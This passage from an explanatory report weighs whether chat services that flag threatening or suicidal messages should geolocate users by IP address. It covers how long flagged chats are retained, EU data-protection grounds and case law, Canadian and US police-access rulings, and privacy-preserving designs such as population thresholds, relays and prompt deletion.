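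In such a case, a service needs to know the user's country to decide against calling the police, so refusing to estimate any location would also remove that protection. A mistaken estimate can do more damage than a delay, for instance if an IP lookup places a user from a tolerant country in a neighbouring one where their confession is a crime. Before disclosing anything, the service should consider what the authority might do to the user, as well as whether that authority covers the right area.

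### What happens to the location afterwards

Google's Location History began as a service that showed users where they had been. Few people who turned it on for that purpose probably expected police to use their data to investigate robberies. According to the Supreme Court, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

Chat services keep flagged conversations for longer than ordinary ones. As of autumn 2025, according to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic kept flagged messages for up to two years and the scores from its safety software for up to seven. OpenAI could store conversations indefinitely if it detected abuse. In the hypothetical service above, software flags about 10,000 people a month who are not in danger. The service would hold about 10,000 of their location records at any time if it deleted them after 30 days, but would eventually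 hold about 840,000 if it kept them for seven years.

A court can require a company to keep chats it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a federal court hearing a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including ones users had deleted. A court later ended that requirement for new chats. Records can also leak. Mireshghallah and Li report that more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, became accessible through public links.

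A stored estimate can mislead whoever reads it later. For example, if a novelist in Leeds writes a violent scene, the service might save "London, possible threat" in her file. Three years later, an employee may see the entry without the story that triggered it or any sign that "London" was where her mobile network connected to the internet.

### IP addresses in European law

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Patrick Breyer sued the German federal government for storing the IP addresses of visitors to its websites. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on his case in 2016, under the GDPR's predecessor. It held that an address that changes between connections is personal data for a website operator if the operator has legal means to identify the visitor with the internet provider's help. German operators could have such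 means, since they could ask the authorities to trace an address after a cyberattack. The address isn't personal data for the operator if identifying the visitor is illegal or would take disproportionate effort.

A chat company rarely needs that argument, because if a user has signed in with a name and email address, it can already link the IP address to a person.

The Court of Justice refined the test in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), holding that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The organisation that collected the data must still tell people who will receive their data. A chat company that sends bare IP addresses to a geolocation vendor therefore keeps its own duties, even if the vendor doesn't know whose addresses they are. Disclosing an IP address alone can also lead to damages. In *Bindl v Commission* (2025),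 the EU's General Court awarded a German man €400 because a European Commission website had caused his IP address to reach Meta in the United States.

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground for processing personal data. One ground in Article 6 is that the processing is necessary to protect the "vital interests" of the user or another person, which covers threats to life. A service could rely on this ground to look up a user's IP address after a message like the one from the man in Leeds.

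The vital interests ground wouldn't justify locating everybody in advance. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a commercial social network can't invoke it in a purely abstract and preventive way. Under the GDPR's introductory text, a company should rely on another person's vital interests only if no other ground clearly applies.

Article 9 sets stricter rules for data about health, sexuality or political opinions. A company can rely on vital interests to process such data only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. An unconscious user meets that condition, but a suicidal user who is still typing may well be capable of consenting, so the company would have to ask for consent or find another exemption.

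For threats against others, a more natural legal ground is the company's "legitimate interests", which include reporting possible crimes to the authorities, according to the GDPR's introductory text. The company normally has to weigh these interests against the user's. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removes the need for that weighing for listed purposes, including preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people.

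All these grounds require the processing to be necessary. A company that plans to refer a case to a national body needs the country and the log entry, so it would have trouble explaining why it also had a model deduce the user's neighbourhood.

### Police requests in Canada and the United States

Constitutional rights in both countries mainly restrict the state, so they affect what police may demand more than what a chat company may volunteer.

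In *R v Bykovets* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada held by five votes to four that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their IP addresses, so a police request for one is a search and normally needs a judge's approval. Calgary police investigating fraudulent purchases from a liquor shop had asked the company that processed the payments for IP addresses, and it gave them two. The majority reasoned that an address can lead investigators to a person's identity and online activity. The dissenting judges thought an IP address alone revealed little, since police already needed authorisation to get the subscriber's name.

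American law treats IP addresses differently. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of a robbery suspect's phone mast records from his mobile operator was a search, even though he had "shared" the data with the operator. The Court said it wasn't deciding about other business records that incidentally reveal location, a description that fits IP addresses fairly well. It also noted that police can act without a warrant to protect someone from imminent harm.

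*Chatrie* extended *Carpenter* in June 2026. The Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location, even when police obtain only a short period of location data from a technology company. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, the vote was 6–3, with five justices behind the majority opinion. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in the case was adequate. NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, concludes that obtaining even small amounts of location data can now be a search.

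It is less clear how the ruling applies to IP addresses. The federal appeals court for the western states has held that people have no expectation of privacy in them. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Valladares and Rajan (2026) asked the Supreme Court to reject that view. They represent James Burns, whom a jury convicted of sexually exploiting children. TikTok had given police the IP addresses that an account used over 23 days. They argue that these addresses revealed his whereabouts over a longer period than the week of records in *Carpenter* covered.

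The facts of the case fit that argument badly. Most of the addresses pointed to South Korea, and only one to Sparks, Nevada. If Burns was the user, as the jury found, and was at home in Nevada, then most of the lookups put him on the wrong continent. The Nevada address mattered because his internet provider could link it to his name, and police then searched his home. The case therefore supports the Canadian majority's concern about identity better than it supports a comparison with tracking. Phone mast records are also more precise than IP lookups. Those in *Carpenter* placed the suspect in an area of at most about 10 square kilometres, while MaxMind's smallest circle covers almost 80.

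American courts don't agree on how far to extend protection to other digital records. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites a decision by Pennsylvania's highest court that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Courts could compare chatbot messages to searches, or to emails and documents, which *Chatrie* treats as private even on a company's servers. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, argues that without legislation, digital privacy protection could peak with that ruling.

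These rulings should do little to delay help in a true emergency, because there is an exception for imminent harm. They matter more when a threat is vague or several weeks old, and in those cases police usually have time to ask a judge.

### Is it abuse or rescue?

Some participants at the Internet Architecture Board's workshop objected to IP geolocation altogether. Iyengar and colleagues record the argument that sending a packet implies consent only to its delivery, so deriving someone's location from the address without their knowledge is an "abuse of network-layer metadata". Most users also cannot opt out without using a VPN or a relay.

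The argument for locating people is that saving a life justifies a short intrusion. The woman in Glasgow hasn't consented to being attacked, and the man who threatened her has a weak claim to keeping his city secret. The workshop report lists disaster relief and law enforcement among the uses of IP geolocation when better signals are unavailable.

How much an IP lookup intrudes on privacy depends on the connection. APNIC notes that an address shared by hundreds of thousands of mobile subscribers identifies practically nobody, but a fixed address that belongs to one home can reasonably count as personal data. Lookups are also more useful for home connections. For a phone, the typical error is around 190 km, so a city-level lookup exposes little but is also unlikely to help rescue anyone.

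The intrusion is brief only if the company deletes the location promptly. If software misreads a short story and the company keeps the writer's location for seven years, the intrusion is long and rescues no one. The privacy objection is much weaker when a service looks up only a country, does so only after a serious threat, and deletes the result. It still applies to the way vendors build their databases, which a chat company can't change by being careful with its own users.

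### Designs that reduce the cost

A radius in kilometres is a poor measure of how much a location reveals. APNIC compares two possible geofeed entries in New South Wales: "Sydney", which covers 5.6 million people, and "Wombat", a village of 225. Australia has about 28 million people, so "Sydney" narrows down the user by a factor of 5 and "Wombat" by more than 120,000. A service could instead set a minimum population for each area it reports. Google designed a system that reported location only in groups of about half a million people, which would usually be enough to identify the country. MaxMind's 5 km minimum radius is also partly meant to protect privacy.

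A relay like Duck.ai's can go further by passing on at most the user's approximate location. The company behind the model then has no user IP address to leak or misuse, but it also has none to give the police. They would have to get the address from the relay's operator, if the operator had kept a record of it.

The screening table shows how many people a service avoids locating if it waits for a credible threat. The service still has to keep IP addresses, ports and times for a while so it can look them up later. If it waits weeks, the IP location database may have changed, so it should use the version from the day of the message.

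A service could delete a location estimate soon after it closes a false alarm and keep only a count of such cases, so that outsiders can check how often they happen. Some companies avoid central storage altogether. Jacobs reports in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant* that Google has started keeping more location data on users' own devices. Google can't hand over data it doesn't have, whether the request comes from police or from someone trying to find a suicidal user.

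Someone who fears a crisis can agree in advance to share a location, and a chatbot can ask a user in distress where they are. Both answer the workshop's objection, but neither would help with the man in Leeds or the woman in Glasgow. APNIC warns of "consent exhaustion", in which people click through so many requests that their agreement means little. Workshop participants feared that replacing IP lookups with explicit requests could lead people to share precise GPS positions when a rough location would have been enough.

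A human reviewer can recognise when software has mistaken a novel, a song lyric or political anger for a threat, and can consider whether the local police would help or harm the user. But the reviewer also reads private messages, and review can prolong storage. Mireshghallah and Li report that Google kept reviewed Gemini conversations for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. A service can limit the intrusion by hiding the user's name and location until the reviewer has decided that the threat is serious. For the message from Leeds, the reviewer could decide this from the man's words alone. The reviewer would need to see the location "London", and the warning that it came from a mobile network, only when choosing whom to call.
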